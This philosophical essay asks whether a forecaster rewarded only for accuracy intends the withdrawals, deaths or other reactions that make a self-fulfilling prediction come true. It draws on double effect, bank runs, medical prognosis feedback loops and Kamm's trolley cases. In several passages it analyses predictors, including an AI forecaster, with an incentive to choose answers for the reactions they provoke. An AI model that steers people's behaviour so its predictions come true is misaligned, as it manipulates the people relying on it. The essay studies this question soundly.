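# Self-fulfilling predictions: whether the actions that make an answer accurate are a means or a side effect

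## Means, side effects and predictions that come true because they are believed

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that comes true because of how people use it. Levmore (2026) points out in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that if the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely. If the recession then arrives, and would not have arrived without the forecast, the forecast was accurate only because people acted on it.

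Suppose the predictor, whether human or machine, is rewarded only for accuracy. The factories that nobody built may have been a means, so that the predictor gave its answer partly because people would act on it and make it right. Or they may have been a side effect, which the predictor foresaw but did not aim at. Philosophers have argued about this distinction for centuries, mostly in discussions of killing.

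### Ends, means and side effects

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots who fight on the same side and who each expect to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. The tactical bomber bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill the people who live next to it. Neither pilot wants the deaths for their own sake. The deaths are a means for the terror bomber, because he relies on them to frighten the enemy, but a side effect for the tactical bomber, whose raid weakens the enemy by destroying the factory and would work just as well if the neighbours were away.

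According to *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, an agent seeks both the end and the means, but causes a foreseen side effect without seeking it.

The terror bomber's raid differs from the tactical bomber's in that the deaths it causes bring about something the pilot wants, the enemy's loss of morale. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in his 1980 Tanner Lectures (Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*), rejects the view that only the terror bomber kills "directly". There is nothing indirect about dropping live bombs on people's heads, and any number of steps may lie between the pilot's hand and the deaths in either raid.

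That is a fact about causes, but intention also depends on the pilot's reasons. Bennett follows G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) in holding that what a person intends depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. Both pilots believe that civilians will die, but only the terror bomber flies his raid partly because he believes it.

The doctrine of double effect gives this difference moral weight. It holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect when it would not be permissible as an intended means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than necessary. A version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949 has four conditions, and an act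 must meet all of them:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to put up with the bad effect.

The terror bomber runs into the third condition. He may regret every death, and he may even be right that an early surrender will save more lives than his raid costs. He still gets his good result out of the bad one, and the condition forbids that. (He fails the second condition too, since to use the deaths as a means is to intend them.)

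The tactical bombing is not justified just because the deaths are a side effect. The good at stake still has to outweigh them, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful way to achieve it. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify it by saying that he only foresaw the death. In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on killing the innocent as a means is absolute. Secular versions of the doctrine can be weaker, requiring only that a harm have a better justification as a means than as a side effect.

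### What an agent intends, and whether it matters

The doctrine combines a claim about the agent's reasons with a claim about right and wrong, and a person can accept one without the other. Bennett agrees that the terror bomber intends the deaths and that the tactical bomber does not, but he warns that no moral difference follows from that alone. The tactical bomber would also rather have the civilians die than call off his raid, and he too needs a pretty good excuse.

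Many philosophers go further and deny that intention settles what a person may do. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, judged that their combined attacks had probably reduced double effect to a minority position in moral philosophy. In one of the best-known attacks, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military site beside a children's hospital. She argues that it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would be intending, and that he should look inward to find out. In her view, the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the site, the hospital and the war.

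McMahan is not persuaded. He argues that a terror bomber who already has his reason for bombing can sensibly ask whether he may act on it, and that most people in history would not have found the question odd. T. M. Scanlon takes an intermediate position, holding that intention does not decide whether an act is permissible but can show what was wrong with how the agent deliberated.

All of these people agree that the two pilots intend different things, but it is unclear whether a predictor that aims at accuracy intends the actions that make its answer accurate. This is the main question about predictors, and it matters even to someone who rejects the doctrine of double effect, because an agent's intentions affect what it will do next. If the civilians move to another town, the terror bomber has to change his route and the tactical bomber does not. Similarly, a predictor that uses people's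 reactions as a means has a reason to choose its answers for the reactions they will produce.

It is also hard to say where an intended means stops, because some effects are so closely tied to the means that it seems artificial to say the agent did not intend them too. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". His first example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) is the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Queues form on a Wednesday and grow as more depositors hear the rumour and try to withdraw their savings. By the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent. Merton stipulates that it had been sound and would have survived for many years without the rumour.

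He drew on this to define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, at first, "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", which then makes the false idea true. He contrasted it with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. It bothered him that the prophet then cites the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

Later writers have loosened the requirement that the belief start out false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who charge an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was violent beforehand, so Biggs refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". An arbitrary belief is one that could have been different and would then have created a different reality.

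King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the requirement. Their definition requires only that the outcome came about because of how someone used the prediction, even if it would have happened anyway. Similarly, a careless bonfire is the cause of a forest fire even if lightning was about to start another. This definition is the most useful one here. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake what caused what, which is unsuitable here because the predictor of interest may understand exactly what is going on.

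Self-fulfilling predictions are a kind of performative prediction, which is any prediction that influences the outcome it is about, whether or not that helps the prediction come true. The term comes from machine learning, where *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) built a general framework for such cases. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, a click becomes more likely. A traffic service's prediction that a road will be empty can lead drivers to choose that road and fill it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses both examples and traces concern about such effects back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts would make themselves inaccurate by influencing the economy.

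Accuracy here means that the answer matches the outcome, so "The bank will fail" is accurate if the bank fails. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the condition for a perfect prediction as ŷ = y, where ŷ is the prediction and y is the outcome. The condition does not depend on why the two are equal. It can be met by an astronomer's date for the comet, which is right because the astronomer worked out where the comet was going, and by the rumour about Millingville's bank, which came true because depositors heard it.

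A long run of successes will not reveal the difference either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes predictors whose influence makes outcomes look as if they had been drawn from the predictors' own stated probabilities. Someone who saw only the predictions and the results could easily conclude that such a predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

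### A bank with two accurate answers

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million, which they may withdraw on any day, and has lent the money out for several years. The loans will bring in $110 million if the bank waits, but only $70 million if it has to sell them today. The bank is solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes, but it cannot pay everybody at once. As long as most depositors leave their money in the bank, each of them can safely do the same. If they all try to withdraw, the bank will run out of money before everyone is paid, so anyone who expects a run has reason to withdraw early.

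Economists call each of these stable patterns an equilibrium. Philip Dybvig shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics partly for a model of bank runs that he built with Douglas Diamond. His prize lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022), is about the model having more than one equilibrium. A rumour of heavy withdrawals can be enough to bring down a bank like the one in the model, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022).

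Suppose the nervous depositors are waiting for a forecaster they all trust to say whether the bank will fail this week. If the forecaster says it will, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if the forecaster says it won't, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Giving either answer therefore makes it accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a very similar case, in which the forecaster is a newspaper's AI and gives numerical probabilities instead of a yes or no.

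It does not matter much what would have happened if the forecaster had said nothing. Suppose the bank would have survived. The prediction "it will fail" reverses that outcome, while "it will not fail" calms the depositors and so produces an outcome that was coming anyway. King and Mertens count both as self-fulfilling prophecies, and would call the first transformative and the second operative.

The depositors need not be gullible, either. Levmore observes that a business owner who understands self-fulfilling prophecies will still hold back after an expert forecasts a recession if the owner thinks others will take the expert seriously. A depositor who sees through a forecast has the same reason to get to the bank early. King and Mertens argue that anyone who brings about a self-fulfilling prophecy on purpose depends on other people being confused about it. That looks too strong for bank runs,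 where it is enough that each depositor expects the others to run.

A forecaster who says a bank will fail may have bet against its shares and want it to fail. The forecast sets off withdrawals that break the bank, and the bet pays off. This forecaster intends the failure and uses the forecast to cause it. The forecast's accuracy is a side effect that the forecaster doesn't need. King and Mertens doubt that "prediction" is still the right word once everyone involved treats the statement only as a way to produce the outcome.

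The other forecaster's aim is more puzzling. This forecaster has no stake in the bank and wants only to be right. As before, the forecast sets off withdrawals that break the bank, but this time the forecaster gains an accurate forecast. If this forecaster is using anything, it is the bank's failure, as a means of making the forecast accurate.

King and Mertens imagine a police captain who wants a computer's predictions of crime "hotspots" to come true and therefore orders especially vigilant patrols there, so that officers record more crime. Chan (2022) notes in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that a forecast can cause what it predicts, so an expert whose reward depends on the forecast may have an incentive to manipulate the world. For example, a forecast of high inflation can cause inflation by prompting people to buy goods before their cash loses value.

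But someone can know that a prediction will fulfil itself without having any such scheme. In another of King and Mertens's cases, doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. King and Mertens write that everyone understood this would happen and that no one intended a poor outcome "per se". The phrase "per se" rules out only that anyone intended the outcome as an end. Whether anyone intended it as a means is still open, and that is also the question about the forecaster.

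Comparing the two accurate answers helps to keep moral feeling from affecting the judgment about means. Experiments by Joshua Knobe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more willing to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it, and most people disapprove of wrecking banks. The answer "It will not fail" also comes true through what the depositors do, but it harms nobody. If a forecaster who wants only to be right uses the run as a means when predicting failure, it is hard to see why the same forecaster would not be using the depositors' calm as a means when predicting survival.

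Unlike the captain, who does something extra to make the prediction come true, the forecaster only answers a question, believing that the bank will fail once the answer is out. On Anscombe's account, the forecaster seems to be using the bank's failure as a means, because that belief helps to explain the answer. But the astronomer's belief that the comet will return also explains the astronomer's answer, and nobody thinks the astronomer is using the comet's return as a means.

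## How acting on a prediction makes it accurate

A forecast cannot break a bank on its own. Depositors have to believe it and withdraw their money, and the bank has to be short of cash when they do. King and Mertens find four steps of this kind in every self-fulfilling prediction:

1. Someone treats the prediction as credible, meaning as something they can rely on.
2. Someone uses it.
3. What it predicts belongs to a system that is sensitive to that use.
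4. The predicted outcome results, because of how the use affected the system.

A prediction that fails at any step is not self-fulfilling. If everyone ignores a forecast, it has no effect. People do rely on the predicted date of the comet's return, and may book a trip to see it, but their bookings don't affect the comet. A prediction can also pass the first three steps and fail at the fourth, because people use it in a way that prevents the outcome, which makes it self-defeating. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) gives the example of a woman who learns that she carries a gene mutation linked to breast cancer, has her breast tissue removed and so does not develop the disease there. Mertens points out that preventing the bad outcome they predict is the whole purpose of most medical tests.

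People find predictions credible for many reasons besides evidence. They may defer to the predictor, like what they hear, follow the crowd, or simply need a prediction and have only this one. That is how a baseless prediction can come true. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described an experiment in which they gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could detect "blooming". They named the children who would supposedly make remarkable gains over the next eight months. In fact they had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, at random. When they tested everyone again eight months later, the IQ scores of the chosen children had risen significantly more than those of the others. The proposed explanation is that the teachers treated children differently when they expected more of them. (King and Mertens cite a later review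 by Jussim and Harber that warns against overstating the size of such effects.)

The teachers may have done nothing more deliberate than expect certain children to do well, and King and Mertens count even that as using a prediction. The predictor does even less, because the actions that make a prediction accurate are usually taken by other people after it is released. So if a predictor uses anything as a means, it uses other people's actions, which it influences only by choosing what to predict.

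### Whether it would have come true anyway

Suppose a teacher hears that a student will succeed and therefore gives her harder exercises. The student rises to the challenge and succeeds. If she would otherwise have failed, King and Mertens call the prediction transformative. If she would have found some other source of motivation and succeeded anyway, they call it operative, though the harder exercises still caused her success.

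King and Mertens also describe a similar case that is not self-fulfilling, which they call self-securing. This time the teacher does not change the exercises, but his high expectations would lead him to mark a mediocre essay generously. The student hands in an excellent essay and earns a high mark without that generosity. The prediction therefore ensured the high mark but did not cause it.

| Kind of prediction | Did people's response produce the outcome? | Would the prediction have been accurate without the response? |
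|---|---|---|
| Transformative | Yes | No |
| Operative | Yes | Yes |
| Self-securing | No | Yes |

Only a transformative prediction depends on people's response to be accurate. If the bank is sound, a prediction that it will fail is transformative, because it will be wrong unless depositors panic. But if the bank will run out of money by Friday whatever depositors do, the prediction would be accurate without a run. A run on Wednesday would change only how and when the bank fails.

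The forecast and the queues could look the same in both cases. The cases differ in what would have happened otherwise, which the forecaster may not know and nobody can observe afterwards. That difference also does not settle what the forecaster intends. A murderer who shoots a man who was about to die of poison still uses the bullet as a means of killing him, particularly if the murderer does not know about the poison.

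### Changing the thing or changing the record

The teacher's expectations could lead to a high mark by improving the student's work or by making the teacher mark the same work more generously. King and Mertens call the first kind of sensitivity substantive, because the thing predicted changes, and the second interpretive, because only its measurement changes. The scope for interpretive sensitivity depends on how the prediction is worded. A teacher has some freedom to decide whether a student has "succeeded", but almost none to decide whether she answered at least forty out of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly.

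Since 2011, many American cities have adopted predictive policing software, which forecasts where and when there will be a lot of crime so that the police can send more patrols there. If the crime rate comes from arrests and police reports, the additional officers will notice more of the crime that was already happening, and the recorded rate will go up even if people behave exactly as before. If the city measured crime in a way that did not depend on the patrols, the same patrols might deter crime or drive offenders elsewhere, making the prediction self-defeating.

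King and Mertens imagine a city where a software bug has made the predictions practically random, without anyone knowing. One captain sends more officers to the predicted hotspots. They record more crime there, and after a month the predictions look accurate. A second captain only changes which officers patrol the hotspots, to share the hard work fairly, and she finds that the predictions are no use. A third tries to spare her officers stress by keeping them away from the hotspots, which then show less crime than predicted. All three captains receive equally worthless predictions, and the first captain's look accurate only because she sent more officers to the hotspots. She may well trust the system more as a result. If the city feeds her figures back into the software, later predictions will also reflect where she sent her officers.

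Nobody here intends to raise the recorded crime rate. The first captain thinks crime exists independently of police activity and sends officers to respond to it. King and Mertens call this a process mistake, which means treating something as independent of one's own activities when those activities affect it. They think that most self-fulfilling predictions arise in this way and that their outcomes are therefore unintended. That seems right in such cases, because a predictor who believes that patrols don't affect the figures cannot be counting on patrols to make the figures match the prediction.

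The mistake also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The data scientists can say they only made a prediction, and the captain can say she only relied on it. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that systems whose predictions influence events create new responsibilities for those who develop, deploy and regulate them, and that algorithmic fairness researchers have paid little attention to this.

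Two of them, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, had already proposed a more specific duty in *Making a Murderer* (2023). They discuss tools such as COMPAS, which estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend and may themselves affect whether the defendant does. They want developers and users to be able to explain how such a tool interacts with the society and institutions around it. A developer who can explain this has at least foreseen the effects, so it makes sense to ask whether they are also a means.

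### A prognosis that nobody can check

In some hospital cases everyone involved foresees the effect, as with the coma patient whose doctors withdrew life support because of a poor prognosis. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller version, in which a fictional 62-year-old called Hans is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect his quality of life to be extremely poor if he ever regains consciousness. They and his family decide to let him die. Death counts as a poor outcome, so the prognosis was accurate.

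If Hans would have done badly on continued treatment, the prognosis was operative. If he would have recovered, it was mistaken and transformative. He dies in both cases, so the doctors can't tell from his death which it was.

The doctors know that Hans will die if they withdraw life support, but it is not obvious that they intend his death. They want to spare him a life that he would have found unacceptable. One could describe his death as their means of doing so, or as a foreseen side effect of ending a treatment that does him no good. They would be delighted if he unexpectedly woke up and recovered, which supports calling his death a side effect. But if he survived in a vegetative state, they would have failed to spare him what they feared, which supports calling it a means.

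People withdraw life support for reasons other than making the prognosis accurate, so its accuracy is a side effect. The same is true of a doctor who prescribes a sugar pill and predicts that it will help. Mertens notes that people use this kind of prediction because they hope it will fulfil itself, but the doctor wants the patient to get better and would hardly care about having been right. A forecaster who wants only to be right is different, because accuracy is then the goal.

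A doctor with a stake in the prognosis comes closer to that forecaster. Hospitals often try new prognostic tests on patients they are also treating. In a review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported that the treating doctors did not know the research results. A doctor who believes in a new test may act on a poor prognosis, and the deaths that follow will appear to confirm it. Mertens and colleagues treat this as confirmation bias, not as a scheme. Still, unlike Hans's family, this doctor has something to gain from an accurate prognosis.

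Doctors may also become too pessimistic without wanting to be proved right. When they are too hopeful, they see the result, often a patient in a condition that the family finds terrible, but when they are too pessimistic, the patient dies and the mistake stays hidden. Doctors who try to learn from every mistake they can see will therefore correct only their excessive optimism. Software that learns from the hospital's records has the same problem, because these deaths appear there as correct predictions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper, suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

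The straightforward way to check a poor prognosis is to continue treatment, but this may leave the patient with the life everyone wanted to avoid. Some evidence comes from patients whose doctors waited. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, mentions documented cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal so that the patient could donate organs, and the patient survived and recovered well. It also reports that the Neurocritical Care Society, a professional body, recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at several hospitals who stayed on life support, where a poor prognosis can turn out to be wrong.

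### A medical model that does harm and looks better for it

Hans is a single patient, but even statistics on many patients may hide that a way of using predictions is harmful, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

In this set-up, patients fall into two groups according to a single feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast or slowly. At first, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. It then adopts a model that gives each group a probability of some outcome, and it treats only the group whose probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients is the same before and after the change.

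Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC, or "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital starts acting on it.

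The result depends on what the treatment does. Let p(Y₁ = 1 | x) be the probability that a patient in group x has the outcome if treated, and p(Y₀ = 1 | x) the probability if untreated. Provided that no outcome is certain or impossible in either group, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that:

- if p(Y₁ = 1 | x) ≥ p(Y₀ = 1 | x) in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling;
- if p(Y₁ = 1 | x) < p(Y₀ = 1 | x) in both groups, it is not.

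Suppose a treatment improves survival, and a hospital now gives it only to the group with the better prognosis. If the hospital used to treat no one, that group now survives more often. If it used to treat everyone, the other group now survives less often. Both changes widen the gap between the groups, which makes patients easier to rank, but in the second case the gap widens because people die whom the treatment would have saved.

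Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has always treated all of these patients, but now wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those its model predicts will live longest, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

As an invented example, suppose that there are 100 patients in each group, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to slow-growing tumours but doubles the number of patients with fast-growing tumours who survive for six months.

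| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

In an appendix to the 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that with two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the better prognosis and the share of the dead who come from the other group. Under the old policy both shares are 60/100, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy they are 60/80 (0.75) and 80/120 (about 0.67), so the AUC is about 0.71. The model therefore looks better under the new policy, although 20 more patients die.

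Checking calibration would have revealed the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance have the outcome. This model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, which was correct while the hospital treated them, but now only 20% survive. Researchers check calibration much less often than ranking. Perfect calibration isn't a good sign here either, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their set-up is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, using it has made no difference to any group's outcomes.

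The AUC can also fall because a treatment works. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients with a high risk of heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks, the gap between them and low-risk patients shrinks, and the AUC may go down. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might then abandon a policy that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

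The proof covers only a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike. But in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. A 2025 paper, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describes a similar danger with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses the machine to a group of patients because a model predicts they have less than a 10% chance of survival, fewer of them may survive, and nobody will notice if improvements to the machine would have helped them.

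In the radiotherapy example, the researchers fitted the model to records from before anyone acted on its predictions. The twenty additional deaths raised its AUC, but they came too late to influence what it predicted. They were not a means to its accuracy, because they don't help explain its answers.

### Five rounds with a fixed prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment with real people that gives an even clearer example of accuracy without any aim at accuracy. The experiment is based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice. A participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. The contents are already settled, so taking both always pays $1 more than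 taking Box B alone. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may still take only Box B, hoping it contains the $3.

In Naito and Shirado's study of 601 participants, 45% took only Box B when told that an AI had made a prediction, and 42% did so when they had also chatted with the AI first, compared with 15.3% when a random generator filled the box. None of the AI systems actually predicted what participants would do, although the chatbot asked them about themselves and had instructions to end by telling them that it knew what they would do.

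In another study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. Unknown to the participants, the prediction was always "only Box B" for 100 of them and always "both boxes" for the other 101. Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the fifth, although the predictions never changed.

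The significant increase came entirely from the group that was always predicted to take both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of them still took Box B alone, so the prediction was correct about 69% of the time. In the other group, the share taking only Box B stayed at around half.

Naito and Shirado describe the result as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs could also explain much of it. In the "both boxes" group, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round and had an obvious reason to take the sure dollar next time. In the other group, Box B was always full, so nobody had a disappointing round to react to. This study had no comparison group with a random generator, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to people's beliefs about AI. The participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy hardly changed over the five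 rounds.

Under both explanations, the prediction helped make itself accurate, because it determined whether Box B was empty. But nobody chose the prediction "both boxes" because of how people would react to it. Naito and Shirado had fixed it in advance and would have kept it even if it had been wrong every time. If they had instead added a sixth round and used whichever prediction had been right more often in the fifth, they would have chosen "both boxes" partly because of how participants had reacted to it.

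## Whether an effect that accuracy depends on must be intended

Naito and Shirado fixed their predictions in advance, so nobody chose "both boxes" for its accuracy. When somebody does choose a prediction for its accuracy, there is a quick argument that they must also intend whatever people do to make it accurate. Take the forecaster who wants only to be right, and who predicts that a sound bank will fail this week:

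1. The forecaster gives the answer "it will fail" in order to be accurate.
2. The answer will be accurate only if depositors act on it by withdrawing their money, and the forecaster knows this.
3. Whoever intends an end also intends everything they know it requires.
4. So the forecaster intends the withdrawals.

If this argument works, anyone who aims to be right and knows that being right depends on people's reactions must intend those reactions, not merely foresee them. The distinction between intended means and foreseen side effects would then collapse for every self-fulfilling prediction of this kind, so I will call this the collapse argument.

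Premises 1 and 2 are true of this forecaster by stipulation, so the argument depends on premise 3. Premise 2 is not true of every predictor, since some don't know that people's reactions matter and some would be right without those reactions.

### What an end requires

Premise 3 is false as it stands. A commuter who intends to catch the 8.15 train knows that the driver has to turn up for work, but she only counts on this and doesn't intend it. Similarly, the astronomer counts on the comet's return without intending it.

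The obvious repair is to limit the premise to things the agent brings about. Anyone who intends an end would then intend everything that they know it requires and that they cause in pursuing it. The astronomer doesn't cause the comet to return, but the forecaster does cause the withdrawals. That would explain why the two cases seemed different, even though both the astronomer and the forecaster answer as they do because of what they believe will happen. The fact that the depositors choose to withdraw their money doesn't rule out that the forecaster intends the withdrawals, since the enemy leaders also choose to surrender, and the terror bomber certainly intends their surrender.

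(Strictly speaking, being accurate doesn't require withdrawals, because "it will not fail" would have been accurate too. That is normal for means. The terror bomber might have won the war with a blockade, and he still intends the deaths once he has chosen to win by causing them. So "requires" has to mean "requires, given how the agent has chosen to pursue the end".)

Anscombe defended something close to the repaired premise in her 1961 essay *War and Murder*, where she called it nonsense to pretend that you don't intend the means you take to your end. Few people would disagree when the means is the forecast itself. It is harder to say whether the withdrawals are also a means the forecaster takes, or only an effect the forecaster causes and happens to need.

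Your plan can depend on an effect of your action without your intending that effect, as the philosopher Frances Kamm shows with an example in her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007). Suppose you intend to open a bottle of wine at the table, and somebody has left the corkscrew on the dessert tray you are about to carry in. You know that you need the corkscrew to open the wine and that you will be bringing it in. But you are carrying the tray for the sake of the dessert, and you need not intend to bring the corkscrew. You might even refuse to make a separate trip for it.

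So the repaired premise isn't quite true either, but that doesn't help the forecaster much. If the law required a bank regulator to publish whatever a certain formula produced, the withdrawals might be like the corkscrew, since the regulator would be publishing anyway. A forecaster who picks the answer for its accuracy has no such separate reason to give it, so if the withdrawals are a side effect, it must be for some other reason.

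### Five people who live because the trolley hits one

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it on to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Many philosophers think that the bystander may turn it, but that it would be wrong to save the five by pushing someone into its path. Double effect seems to explain the difference. Someone who pushes a person in front of the trolley needs it to hit that person, whereas turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty.

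In her Loop case, Judith Jarvis Thomson extended the side track so that it curves back towards the five. If the trolley did not hit the one person and stop, it would go round and kill the five from the other side. The five now live only because the trolley hits the one. In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao describes why this was a serious challenge to double effect. Thomson thought that a bystander who turned the trolley would intend to hit the one, but that turning it was still permissible because the extra track could hardly make a moral difference. If she was right about both, double effect forbids something permissible.

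Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, stipulates that if the five weren't there, the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main track rather than come round the loop and kill the one from behind. Without this stipulation, someone could say that the one was alive only because the five were shielding him.

The bystander in Loop resembles the forecaster. Neither wants the effect for its own sake, and both know they will fail without it. A good argument that the bystander does not intend the trolley to hit anyone might also show that the forecaster does not intend the withdrawals.

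### Acting because an effect will occur

Kamm has such an argument. She thinks that an agent can do something *because* it will have an effect without doing it *in order that* the effect occur, and that only someone who acts in order that it occur intends it. A principle that uses this distinction is called the doctrine of triple effect, since it adds a third relation to intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. (Otsuka notes that she does not endorse the doctrine without qualification.)

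Kamm's main example is the Party case. You want to throw a party in order to have fun. It will leave a big mess, and you wouldn't throw it if you had to clean up alone. But you expect your friends to feel indebted to you and therefore help. You throw the party because they will feel indebted, in the sense that you would otherwise call it off, but it would be odd to say that you throw it in order to make them feel indebted. In her terms, fun is your primary reason, and your friends' help is a secondary reason, which removes an objection to acting on the primary one.

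This matters because it conflicts with a common way of finding out what someone intends, which Kamm (2004) calls the Counterfactual Test in *Failures of Just War Theory*. It involves checking whether the agent would have a reason not to act if the effect would not occur but everything else stayed the same. If the civilians were going to survive the bombs, the terror bomber would have a reason not to bomb, but the tactical bomber would not.

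By this test, the forecaster intends the withdrawals. If depositors were going to ignore the forecast, the bank would survive and the forecast would be wrong, so the forecaster would have a good reason not to give it. But the host in the Party case would also have a reason not to act if her friends weren't going to feel indebted, and Kamm thinks the host clearly doesn't intend them to. Kamm concludes that the test is inadequate.

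Her counterexample casts doubt on the step from "she wouldn't have done it otherwise" to "she intended it", but it gives no reason to doubt that an effect is unintended if the agent would have acted just as willingly without it. The counterexample has the same limit when applied to the mathematical versions of the test, which check whether a predictor would answer differently if its answer could not affect the outcome.

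Kamm treats Loop as another Party case. The bystander's original problem is that the trolley is about to hit the five from the front. Turning it away solves that problem but creates a new one, because the trolley will come round and hit them from behind. Its hitting the one person on the side track solves the new problem. So the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit that person, but in order to stop it from hitting the five from the front.

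One could try to describe the forecaster in the same way. Someone has asked whether the bank will fail, and the forecaster wants to give an answer. The answer "It will fail" looks likely to be wrong because the bank is sound, but the depositors will panic when they hear it and make the bank fail. On this description, the forecaster gives the answer because the depositors will panic, but not in order to make them panic.

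### Three marks of intending

Kamm also needs something to put in place of the Counterfactual Test, and she takes it from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman discusses the two bombers as well. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes, he explains that he is mainly interested in the ordinary psychology behind the moral principle, which is also what matters for a forecaster. As Kamm reads him, people who intend something show it in three ways:

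- They look for means of bringing it about.
- They pursue it, so that if one way fails they will try another.
- They rule out other intentions that conflict with it.

These marks of intention concern how an agent plans and acts, so they can apply to machines too. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque formalized Bratman's three roles for intention, including the conditions under which an artificial agent may give up a goal.

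Kamm argues that the bystander in Loop shows none of the marks. It is easier to tell whether the forecaster shows them if she is a newspaper columnist, because a columnist has some freedom in what she writes.

A forecaster that can only answer yes or no has little opportunity to look for ways of starting a run. It can only work out whether each answer would be right, which includes predicting how depositors would respond. The columnist can choose the headline, the day of publication, and whether to mention that the branches open at nine. If she compares these options by how many depositors each would bring to the bank, she is looking for means of causing withdrawals.

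Kamm addresses trying again with a case called Extra Push. Suppose that the trolley, once turned, would jump over the one person and carry on round to the five unless an extra push made it hit him. The push plays no part in first turning the trolley away from the five, so a bystander who gave it would be acting specifically to hit the one, and would clearly intend to hit him. But Kamm says that someone who turns the trolley in Loop need not be willing to give the push.

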